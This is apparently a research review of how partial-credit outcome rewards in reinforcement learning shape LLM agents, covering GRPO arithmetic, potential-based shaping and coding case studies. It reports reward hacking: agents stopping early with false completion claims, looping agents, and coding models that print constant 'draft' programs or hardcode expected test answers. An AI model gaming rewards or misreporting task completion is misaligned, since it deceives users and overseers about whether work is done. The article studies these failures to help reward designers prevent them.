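# Partial credit in outcome rewards and the behaviours it teaches agents

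## What partial credit is and how a reward changes an agent's behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program through repeated attempts at a task. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make what it did in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method to turn large language models into agents, which operate software to carry out a job over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than five hundred works on the subject.

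The simplest scoring rule gives an agent 1 at the end of a job if everything is done and 0 otherwise. Partial credit is reward above the minimum for an attempt that did not fully succeed. It can help an agent learn jobs that it almost never finishes at first, but the same arithmetic can also reinforce the habit of leaving a job unfinished.

### One task and its scores

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user asks an agent to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and to switch off two other alarms, Gym and Work. The agent's success depends on three automatic checks: the wake-up alarm is set to 06:00, Gym is off, and Work is off. The agent's progress at any moment is the share of these checks that pass.

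The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that training adjusts. A language model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next piece of text, based on everything that came before. A trajectory is one attempt at a task, from first action to last. Ma and colleagues describe three trajectories for the alarm task. In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In attempt B, it sets the wake-up alarm and switches off the Gym alarm, then declares the task complete with the Work alarm still on. In attempt C, it does everything the task requires.

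An outcome reward is a score that the agent receives once, at the end of a trajectory, for what it achieved. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, write down the two common versions for a task with M checks:

- Binary reward: r = 1 if all M checks pass, and 0 otherwise.
- Pass fraction: r = (number of checks that pass) / M.

Attempts A, B and C score 0, 0 and 1 under the binary reward, and 0, 2/3 and 1 under the pass fraction.

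Designers implement the second rule in different ways. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, reward a coding agent with the fraction of requested checks it satisfies, so 3 out of 12 earns 0.25. The reward drops to zero if the agent breaks any test of behaviour that already worked. *T1* (2026), a technical report on training an agent to work in a computer terminal, instead divides the number of passing checks by 20, whatever the task's total. A complete solution to a task with four checks, the median in the training set, therefore earns 0.2, while passing half the checks in a twenty-check task earns 0.5.

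### From a score to a changed policy

A scoring rule can change an agent's behaviour even if the agent neither knows the rule nor aims for a high score. In Mehta and colleagues' set-up, the agent never sees the tests that grade the requested work. The training algorithm uses the reward only afterwards, to raise the probability of actions from trajectories that scored well and lower the probability of actions from those that scored badly.

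"Well" needs a point of comparison. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from other attempts at the same task. The current policy makes a group of attempts, and each attempt i with reward Rᵢ gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards spread around their mean. A positive advantage for an attempt makes its actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

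Suppose the policy makes four attempts at the alarm task and only the last succeeds, so that the binary rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25. The squared distances from it average 0.1875, which gives a standard deviation of 0.433. Each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58, and the success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73. (Some software computes the standard deviation with n − 1 in place of n, which gives −0.5 and +1.5. Nothing below depends on the choice.)

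GRPO with an outcome reward applies one advantage to the entire trajectory. If the agent in the successful attempt looked at the alarm list twice for no reason, the second look becomes more likely too. If one of the three failures was attempt B, which got two of the three alarms right, the algorithm penalizes it as much as an attempt that changed nothing.

Now suppose all four attempts fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. Practical versions of the formula add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and each advantage comes out as 0. The policy doesn't change, so the developer has paid for four attempts from which the agent learned nothing. This is called an all-fail group. Four successes also leave the policy unchanged, but in that case the agent has less left to learn.

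### Why designers add partial credit

All-fail groups are common wherever tasks are hard. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, a group of G attempts is unanimous (all right or all wrong) with probability q^G + (1 − q)^G. Mehta and colleagues calculate that 43% of groups of eight carry no signal when the success rate is 10%, and 66% when it is 5%. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that the share of unanimous groups in real training runs can be higher than the average success rate suggests, because tasks differ in difficulty and very easy and very hard ones both produce unanimous groups. In their logs from training on school mathematics with groups of four, 69% of groups were unanimous. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SpeechGym*, trained a voice agent for customer service and found that only 16% of groups gave it a training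 signal under an all-or-nothing reward.

This problem also occurs without GRPO. *T1* compared each attempt with a second network's prediction instead of with a group, and still found complete successes "too rare to provide a useful learning signal" under a binary reward. The paper gives this as its reason for giving credit for each check.

The table applies the GRPO formula to three groups of four attempts at the alarm task, first with the binary reward and then with the pass fraction.

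| Progress of the four attempts | Advantages, binary reward | Advantages, pass fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.90, −0.90, +0.30, +1.51 |
| 0, 0, 2/3, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 | −0.96, −0.96, +0.58, +1.35 |
| 2/3, 1, 1, 1 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 | −1.73, +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 |

The first row shows the benefit of partial credit, since a group that previously gave no training signal now reinforces the attempts that got further. But attempt B's advantage of +1.51 applies to everything it did, including stopping with the Work alarm on and saying the task was complete. In the second row, B's advantage changes from −0.58 to +0.58, even though the group includes a fully successful attempt. Only in the third row, where the policy already succeeds most of the time, does partial credit make no difference. So the risk of reinforcing half-finished work is greatest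 when success is rare, which is also when designers most want the extra signal.

How finely the reward grades the work seems to matter little. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) compares a binary reward with a graded one over five training runs each. The binary reward left the agent worse than before training in four of its five runs, while the graded reward improved it in four. A version of the graded reward with only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the lead over the binary reward. Any difference in reward helps within a group of attempts that would otherwise all be scored as failures.

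There are other ways to get that difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, suggests either a reward with a range of values or an algorithm that rejects groups whose attempts all score the same. Nie and colleagues give every success +1 and every failure −1 regardless of the rest of the group, and they raise accuracy on the mathematics test from 28.4% to 73.8% without partial credit. Pu and colleagues make more attempts. At a 5% success rate, increasing the group from 8 attempts to 32 raises the share of groups with mixed results from 34% to 81%. When they trained on simulated phone apps with groups of 32, all-fail groups disappeared within about ten steps, and replacing the binary reward with the pass fraction lowered the final score by 1.8 points. That drop is weak evidence that partial credit does harm, because it comes from a single run. On the same benchmark, though with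 other models, Ma and colleagues found that repeated runs of one method had standard deviations from half a point to more than five. The result is better evidence that an agent with enough attempts can do without partial credit, although the extra attempts take a lot of computing on long tasks.

### Credit at the end and credit along the way

An agent can earn partial credit and still receive its reward only at the end of a task. Mehta and colleagues and the developers in *T1* give credit for each satisfied check, but the agent receives one number after its last action. *DeepSeekMath* calls this arrangement outcome supervision and distinguishes it from process supervision, in which each step gets its own score.

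Credit for intermediate steps depends heavily on what counts as progress. Fan and colleagues add 0.1 for every tool call that executes successfully and subtract 0.1 for every one that fails, in addition to the all-or-nothing outcome reward. Four failed conversations might then score 0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 instead of four zeros, and the share of groups the agent can learn from rises from 16% to 99.6%. Ma and colleagues rerun the task's checks after every turn and reward the change in progress. The two rules score attempt A on the alarm task differently. Reading the alarm list is a successful tool call, so it would earn 0.1 under the first rule, but it earns nothing under the second because no alarm has changed.

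Reward shaping means adding rewards along the way to speed up learning. One kind assigns each state a number, called a potential, and bases the added reward on changes in that number. This kind provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Fan and colleagues note that their bonus is not of this kind.

### Scores that train and scores that only measure

Developers also score agents after training to compare them on benchmarks. These scores may give partial credit too, but they don't change the agent's policy. Developers can use the same check for training and benchmarking, and Fan and colleagues take their outcome reward unaltered from an existing benchmark for customer-service agents. Mehta and colleagues use different measures. They train on the fraction of checks passed, then report how often the agent passes outright on six separate benchmarks. A benchmark that gives half marks for half-finished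 work can make a careless agent look better than it is, but an agent can learn carelessness from it only if someone trains the agent on it.

### Reward hacking and the behaviours at issue

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimizing a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true goal, leads to poor results on the goal itself. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the average proxy score can never lower the average true score. They prove that this holds across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, only when one of the two rewards is constant.

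The pass fraction fails that test. A policy that always completes two of the three alarm changes and then stops averages 0.67 under the pass fraction but never finishes the task. A policy that completes all three half of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5. Training on the pass fraction therefore favours the first policy, while training on the binary reward favours the second. Experiments are needed to show whether a real training run ends up near the first policy, because the theorem does not settle that.

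*Correlated Proxies* (2024) sets a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs when the policy does worse on the true goal than before training. By that standard, an agent that finishes more tasks than before is not hacking its reward, even if all its remaining failures look like attempt B.

Three behaviours are at issue in what follows:

- An early stop is an agent ending its own attempt with required work undone and budget left.
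- A false completion claim is its statement that a task is finished when it is not.
- A half-changed environment consists of files, records or settings left between their starting state and the requested one.

Attempt B shows all of them at once, but they don't always occur together. The agent in attempt A stops early and makes a false claim without touching an alarm, and an agent that runs out of turns can leave the phone half-changed without choosing to stop or claiming anything.

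Partial credit can also encourage an agent to keep working. *T1* reports that in experiments with a smaller model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably as the agent tried to pass more checks. Agents can learn to stop early without partial credit, too. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026) gives an example from Shopify, whose model learned during training to explain why it could not help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

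To show that a reward caused one of these behaviours, an experimenter has to train the same starting model on the same tasks, change only the reward, repeat the runs, and count the behaviour as well as the success rate. Ma and colleagues come close to this standard on a related question. They trained agents with and without a discount that shrinks a reward by 5% for every turn before it arrives, with three runs each. With the discount, attempts were 9% and 20% shorter than under ordinary GRPO at two model sizes. Without it, their length stayed close to GRPO's, which shows that the discount shortened them.

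Other comparisons give weaker evidence of a reward's effect. Fan and colleagues counted behaviours before and after training, and found that unauthorised changes to records fell from 23% to 10% of tasks. This comparison measures the effect of the training as a whole and cannot separate the step rewards from the outcome reward. *T1* reports large gains with partial credit, but its runs also differ in training data and starting model, and the report states that its comparison does not isolate the reward. The weakest evidence is the observation that a trained agent stops halfway or overstates its work. Where the developer has not published the training reward, the habit could as easily come from the model's pretraining data, its instructions, or a limit on output length.

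## The bicycle that rode in circles and the theorem on safe extra rewards

In 1998, an agent on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles because its designers rewarded it for approaching a goal. A year later, three researchers proved which kind of extra reward can never cause such a failure. Their theorem also applies to agents that stop early, but only under a condition that partial credit does not meet.

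### Two agents that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. An agent that can barely balance almost never reaches a distant goal, so in their first experiments they also rewarded it for riding towards the goal, but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent ended up riding in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation that the circling "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

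On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, a bicycle gets about 40 metres closer to a distant goal during half of each lap and moves the same distance away during the other half. The agent was rewarded for getting closer and not penalised for moving away, so it gained reward on every lap, whereas riding straight to the goal would have earned the reward for those 40 metres only once.

Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without a time limit it can repeat this until it has collected more than the reward for reaching the goal.

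OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar failure in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for completing it. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

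CoastRunners' points were part of the game, while Randløv and Alstrøm added their reward to help the agent learn. Google DeepMind (2020) still treats the boat as a case of reward shaping, because the points were meant to lead the player towards the finish. In both cases the agent could collect reward for the same progress many times.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* when a designer can add rewards without changing which policy is best. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts their example of a robot footballer that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

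When an agent takes action a in state s and moves to state s′, it receives a reward R from the task itself. A discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a reward's value. The designer trains the agent on R + F, where F is the extra reward, but cares only about R.

Ng and colleagues' solution starts from a potential Φ (phi), which gives every state a number. The designer may choose any numbers. The extra reward for a step is then

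F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

By the theorem, every policy that is optimal for R + F is also optimal for R, and vice versa. If the potential of the bicycle's position rises as it nears the goal, the agent earns reward for approaching and loses it again for retreating. In Klassen's row of positions, a step back now loses an extra 3, so going forward and back loses 2 in total, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

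The proof rests on a cancellation. Consider an attempt that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its extra rewards, with discounting, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))]

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every other potential between the start and the end cancels in the same way, which leaves

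total extra reward = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum, so the total depends only on where the attempt starts, where it ends and, if there is discounting, how long it takes, not on the route in between.

The agent therefore can't gain an advantage by going in circles. With γ = 1, a lap that returns to its starting state adds Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0, however many times it approaches the goal. With γ below 1, a lap of L steps adds (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which is a small loss if the potential is positive and a small gain if it is negative. The gains from endless laps add up to only −Φ(s₀), the same as for any other endless path.

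The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted. The same reasoning applies from any later state. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Forbes and colleagues explain that shaping changes this value to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the best. Klassen adds that the identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also remains nearly optimal.

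Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, offers another explanation of why this is safe. For algorithms that learn by updating an estimate of Q, Wiewiora proves that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no such rewards but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are good, and the learner can correct that guess with experience.

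The form is also necessary in a limited sense. Ng and colleagues show that any other added reward may lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows something further about the task. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), every such reward can be exploited in some task. The same reward may still be harmless in a particular task. On a one-way track, a bicycle can't circle, so rewarding it for moving forward does no damage. But the reward is safe there because of the track, so a designer who trains one agent on many tasks would have to check each of them.

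### What happens when the attempt stops

Ng and colleagues also considered tasks with several stages. In an experiment that Klassen describes, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal, and its potential rose with the number of flags it had collected. This potential is close to the share of the task completed. But the agent could not submit partial work, such as two flags, because the task ended only at the goal.

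That difference matters because the total extra reward includes γ^N Φ(s_N), the discounted potential of the final state. If every attempt ends in the same state and γ = 1, this term is the same for all of them, so it can't favour any. An agent that can choose where to stop also chooses how much of this reward it gets.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this can reverse an agent's preference between two end states. The first state gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000. If the agent enters them from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 100 + 10γ and 1,000γ. The second state therefore earns more whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and designers usually set γ close to 1.

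Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero in whatever state an attempt ends, even if it ended because time ran out. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in attempts that pass through it. He had earlier proposed cancelling the extra reward for the final step, but this fails because the agent keeps the potential it had built up by the step before.

Under this condition, an agent that stops partway through the alarm task keeps no partial credit. Let Φ be progress and γ = 1. In attempt B, the agent earns 1/3 for each of the two alarms it gets right, then stops with the third still wrong. The potential drops from 2/3 to 0 when it stops, so the agent loses the 2/3 it had earned. The table compares this with attempt A, in which the agent changes nothing, and attempt C, in which it finishes the task.

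| Attempt | Extra reward while working | Extra reward on stopping | Task reward (binary) | Total | Total if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +2/3 | −2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| C | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the loss on stopping is included, the total rewards are exactly the binary rewards. The pass fraction equals the extra reward the agent collects while working, without that final loss, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The guarantee also doesn't cover Ma and colleagues' reward for changes in progress, because it too lets the agent keep its final potential.

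Partial credit at the end of an attempt still avoids the bicycle's failure, because the checks run only once. An agent earns nothing extra by switching the Gym alarm off, on and off again. The only danger is that partial credit will distort the agent's decision about when to stop.

Partial credit doesn't always change the best policy either. Attempt C beats attempt B under the pass fraction too, so an agent that can finish reliably and without penalty should still finish. The preference can change when finishing is risky. Suppose that two alarms are right and the agent can try to change the third. It succeeds with probability p, and if it fails, the app restores all its old settings. Under the binary reward, stopping earns 0 and continuing earns p on average, so continuing is always better. Under the pass fraction, stopping earns 2/3, so the agent does better to stop whenever p is below 2/3.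 If the binary reward is added to the pass fraction, the agent still does better to stop when p is below 1/3.

An effort penalty can also make stopping the better choice under the pass fraction, even if a failed last step leaves the earlier work intact. Continuing then raises the expected binary reward by p, but the expected pass fraction by only p/3. If the effort penalty for the extra step is 0.1 and p is 0.2, continuing is worthwhile only under the binary reward.

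Grześ's condition would remove these incentives, but it would also remove the training signal from groups of failed attempts when developers use GRPO with one score per attempt. If four attempts fail with progress of 0, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, potential-based shaping cancels the partial credit that distinguishes them. All four totals become zero, and the agent learns nothing from the group. Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm also uses the timing of rewards, so that the agent learns from the gain of 1/3 when it sets an alarm.

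*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) proposes a compromise. Its agent follows instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in a grid world and receives a bonus for completing relevant smaller tasks, such as going to the ball. It can earn each bonus only once per attempt, which rules out circling. The algorithm subtracts the bonuses at the end if the agent completes the whole instruction, but not if it fails, so failed attempts can still differ in reward. This is safe only if the bonuses are small compared with the reward for success.

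### What the theorem leaves open

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that theorists know when the best policy for a shaped task is also best for the original, but know much less about when the shaped task is easier to learn. The classical guarantee also assumes that the potential stays fixed, while many current methods change it during training. Later proofs cover potentials that change over time, but they give designers little guidance on how such changes affect training with neural networks.

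Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much the choice of potential matters. Their agent had to cross a small grid divided by a line of wall or lava with a single opening. It saw only the patch of grid around it and had no memory. Stepping into lava ended the attempt with no task reward. They used the same training algorithm and settings in every condition and repeated each condition ten times.

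They tested two potentials that satisfied Grześ's condition, one based on the straight-line distance to the goal and the other on the shortest path around obstacles. For comparison, they tried a bonus that rewarded moving toward the goal but did not penalise moving away, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's. The table gives the results for the lava grid with the wider of two fields of view.

| Reward | Average success rate during training | Success rate at the end | Early attempts that ended in lava |
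|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 56% | 76% | 23% |
| Plus straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 53% |
| Plus shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 29% |
| Plus bonus for approach only | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The approach-only bonus prevented learning in all 20 runs across the two grids, and the agents looped in almost every attempt. Khabibullaev and Dandekar prove that this rule rewards any loop in which the distance to the goal changes. On their grid, stepping back and forth forever between two neighbouring squares yields a discounted reward of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal.

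Both potentials have the same guarantee, but only the shortest-path version helped. The agent's main difficulty was finding the opening, and the shortest path runs through it, while a straight line may lead into the lava. The shortest-path potential's advantage over the task reward alone was barely significant with the wider view (p = 0.0499) but clearer with the narrower one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential did not detectably change how fast the agent learned.

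The deaths in lava bear directly on agents that stop early. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potentials were negative, rising from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava was also an end state with potential 0. Halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential was −0.5, stepping into lava therefore gave an immediate extra reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. The extra rewards over a whole attempt had the same total either way, so dying was never the best policy. The experimenters predicted that dying would still attract an agent early in training, and the early deaths fit that prediction. But the immediate reward can't explain everything, because the shortest-path potential also rewarded stepping into lava and increased deaths much less with the wider view.

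The same arithmetic applies to the alarm task. If the designer defines the potential as minus the share of work remaining, it starts at −1, and an agent that quits immediately receives +1. If the potential is the share of work done, an agent that quits immediately receives nothing, and one that quits later receives a penalty. The two definitions differ by a constant and lead to the same best policy, but an agent that learns from each step gets opposite signals about stopping.

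Even a well-chosen potential can fail. On the wall grid with the narrower view, all 10 runs without shaping learned, but 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was a small bonus the agent receives at every step when the potential is negative and γ is below 1. They shifted the potential to turn that bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the cause remains unknown.

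Designers also continue to use extra rewards without any guarantee. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write reward functions for grid-world tasks. In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, reaching the goal in only about 5% of attempts. Other generated functions for this task worked well. Across ten runs, the average success rate was 58%, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points.

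Rewards written by people also gave mixed results. They raised success on the key-and-door task from 2% to 100% but lowered it from 27% to 18% on a task that involved crossing four rooms.

A common precaution is to give a bonus only the first time the agent reaches a milestone. Wang and colleagues argue that this stops the agent from collecting the bonus repeatedly but can still change which trajectory it prefers. They did not measure the effect, but a simple example shows how it arises. Suppose the reward for a task shrinks the longer the agent takes, and picking up a key earns a one-time bonus of 0.2. An agent that goes straight through an open door earns 0.9. An agent that first detours for the key, which it doesn't need, earns 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for the key. The detour brings the total to 1.0, so it scores higher even though the agent finishes the task either way.

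## Credit for programs that run but give the wrong answer

A language model that writes a whole program in one reply cannot skip later steps, but it can still submit a program that doesn't attempt the problem. In 2025, a model learned to do this in two training runs that gave a fifth of the full reward to any program that ran to the end, even if its answer was wrong.

### Graded rewards since CodeRL

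Developers usually judge a generated program with unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares its output with the right answer. In 2022, Le, Wang and colleagues, in *CodeRL*, used these tests to score programs on four levels:

- −1.0 if the program does not compile
- −0.6 if it crashes when run on the tests
- −0.3 if it runs but fails any test
- +1.0 if it passes every test

On a scale from 0 to 1, a program that crashes earns 0.2. A program that runs but is wrong earns 0.35, whether it fails one test or all of them.

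Le and colleagues then subtracted the score of a baseline program from each program's score. The model wrote the baseline by always choosing the most probable next piece of text. A wrong program that runs therefore gets +0.3 if the baseline crashed, and 0 if the baseline also ran but gave a wrong answer. This let the model learn from wrong programs that were better than its usual output. Correct programs were rare at the time, and even after training, the model solved only a little over 2% of the problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on its first attempt.

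Later projects gave credit for individual tests, and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them. The developers of MiMo, a language model from Xiaomi, gave harder tests more weight. DELTA began training with the pass fraction and later switched to a binary reward, while PRIME used the pass fraction in its coding experiments. Li and colleagues note that none of these projects closely examined the effect of the pass fraction on its own.

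### A reward of 0.2 for running without an error

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write in programming languages with little public code. They used GRPO with groups of 32 attempts per problem and usually gave a binary reward, but an appendix reports the results of adding partial credit.

Qwen3 4B, a model with four billion parameters, learned to solve programming-contest problems in the language Lua. In two runs, a program earned a reward of 0.2 if it ended without an error but gave wrong output on a test. A program that crashed still earned 0, and one that passed every test still earned 1.

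The table shows how often the trained models' programs passed every test. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces are collections of contest problems. The training problems came from Codeforces, and the experimenters held back 105 other Codeforces problems for this comparison.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench | Held-back Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| With partial credit, run 1 | 18.57% | 13.33% |
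| With partial credit, run 2 | 20.16% | 15.62% |

The appendix's text names the Fortran model as the one trained with the binary reward, but its table lists the Lua model. The table must be right, because the Fortran model scored only 15% on LiveCodeBench.

During training, the models' average reward from partial credit rose faster than their reward from correct programs. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also read some of the models' answers and found that the models often said they were giving a "draft" and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

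This is the closest a model writing a single program can come to stopping early. The model admitted the work was unfinished by calling the program a "draft", so this isn't quite a false completion claim. But it never wrote a final version, and what it said about the program had no effect on its reward.

The difference on LiveCodeBench is weaker evidence than it appears, because two other Lua runs with the binary reward, at the same group size and sampling temperature, scored 19.87% and 21.58%, and one of the runs with partial credit beat one of these. The gap of 9 to 11 points on Codeforces is much larger, although only one run with the binary reward has a score there. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues do not report how many programs ignored the problem under each reward, so it is unclear how much of the gap those programs explain. Still, the runs started from the same model and used the same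 training problems, and the new behaviour was exactly what the partial credit rewarded.

Before training, the model solved 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, and both runs with partial credit improved on that considerably. They would therefore not count as reward hacking on that benchmark by the threshold in *Correlated Proxies*, although they do under the ordinary definition.

The same team also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only the public tests, the examples shown in the problem statement. The models could earn this credit by writing the expected answers into the program, and they again described the results as drafts. The paper gives no scores for this version. The team decided against both kinds of partial credit.

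### When giving up earns more

A simple calculation shows why a model might learn to print "0". Suppose that it can either print a constant, which earns 0.2 for certain, or make an honest attempt. The honest attempt is correct with probability p, crashes with probability x, and otherwise runs but gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is

p + 0.2(1 − p − x) = 0.2 + 0.8p − 0.2x

The honest attempt's average reward is less than 0.2 whenever p is below x/4. If p = 0.1 and x = 0.6, the honest attempt earns 0.16 on average and the constant earns 0.2. Under a binary reward, the honest attempt would earn 0.1 on average and the constant would earn nothing, unless the constant was the right answer to every test.

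Which strategy earns more depends on how often programs crash as well as how often they succeed. If the model learns to avoid errors in Lua and x falls to 0.3, an honest attempt earns 0.22 and becomes the better choice, even though p is still 0.1. Partial credit rewards learning to write Lua that runs, which would eventually make honest attempts earn more, but it also rewards printing a constant, which is much easier to learn.

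GRPO turns this difference into a training signal. In a group of 32 attempts where 3 programs are correct, 10 run but are wrong, and 19 crash, the average reward is 0.156. The correct programs get an advantage of +2.95, the programs that ran but were wrong get +0.15, and the crashes get −0.55. If one of the ten wrong programs only printed "0", training would make that program more likely, even though three other attempts solved the problem.

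Lowering the credit for running without a crash from 0.2 to 0.05 would help in this group, because the wrong programs would then score below the average. It would not help in a group with no correct program. If half the attempts crash and half run but give the wrong output, GRPO gives the crashes an advantage of −1 and the wrong programs +1 whether the partial credit is 0.2 or 0.02, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

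Once every attempt at a problem prints a constant, the model learns nothing more from that problem, just as when every attempt fails. This is one simple way training can stall on answers that earn a middling score. The model can then return to really trying to solve the problem only through what it learns from other problems.

### DeepCoder's all-or-nothing rule

In *DeepCoder*, Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) chose a binary reward for a coding model with 14 billion parameters. A program earned 1 only if it passed every test they ran. Some problems had hundreds of tests, so they ran only the 15 hardest, judging difficulty by input length. A program that failed even one test, exceeded the time limit or came in the wrong format earned 0.

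They rejected a reward of K/N for passing K out of N tests, saying that the model might print the expected answers to the tests it can see or write programs that handle only the easy cases. They do not report a training run that tested this.

The binary reward did not remove the first danger entirely. Luo and colleagues found that problems with fewer than five tests encouraged the model to recognise common test inputs and print memorised answers, since a program could earn the full reward that way. They removed those problems from the training set.

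DeepCoder also had little need for partial credit, because most of its training attempts already succeeded. Its reward was binary, and the average rose from 0.6 to 0.7 during training. The starting model solved 53.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems used for evaluation, and the finished model solved 60.6%.

A binary reward can also work when success is much rarer. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B in Fortran, where the model solved the training problems in only 0.09% of attempts before training. At that rate, if all the problems were equally hard, only about 3% of groups of 32 attempts would contain a correct program. The reward stayed at zero for the first several steps, but then the model began to learn. Over the whole run, 6.64% of its attempts were correct. The team also gave the model some help by adding advice about common Fortran mistakes to the prompts.

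### Credit for each test passed

A program that prints "0" can pass only the tests whose answer is 0, so the pass fraction is harder to exploit than a reward for running without errors. Li and colleagues tested whether rewarding the pass fraction also makes models better at programming. They trained three models with each reward for 768 steps and kept all other settings the same. With one model, they repeated the comparison using RLOO, an algorithm that also compares attempts within a group but does not divide by the standard deviation.

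The table gives average results on two sets of test problems. "One attempt" is the chance that a single program passes every test, and "16 attempts" is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

| Model and algorithm | One attempt, binary | One attempt, pass fraction | 16 attempts, binary | 16 attempts, pass fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
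| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

With the first model and GRPO, the pass fraction sped up learning early in training, but the binary reward caught up. By the end, the two versions of this model solved almost the same training problems, differing on only 97 of 3,521. Starting with the pass fraction and switching to the binary reward after 256 steps gave no clear gain either. The differences were mostly small with a single attempt, but the pass fraction did worse with 16 attempts in all four comparisons.

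In one problem, training on the pass fraction favoured an approach that could not be made to work. The task was to replace each number in a grid with the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One program multiplied all the numbers together and then divided by each in turn. This created enormous integers and eventually exceeded the time limit, but the program still passed 84% of the tests. Another program was closer to a proper solution but contained a logical error and scored lower.

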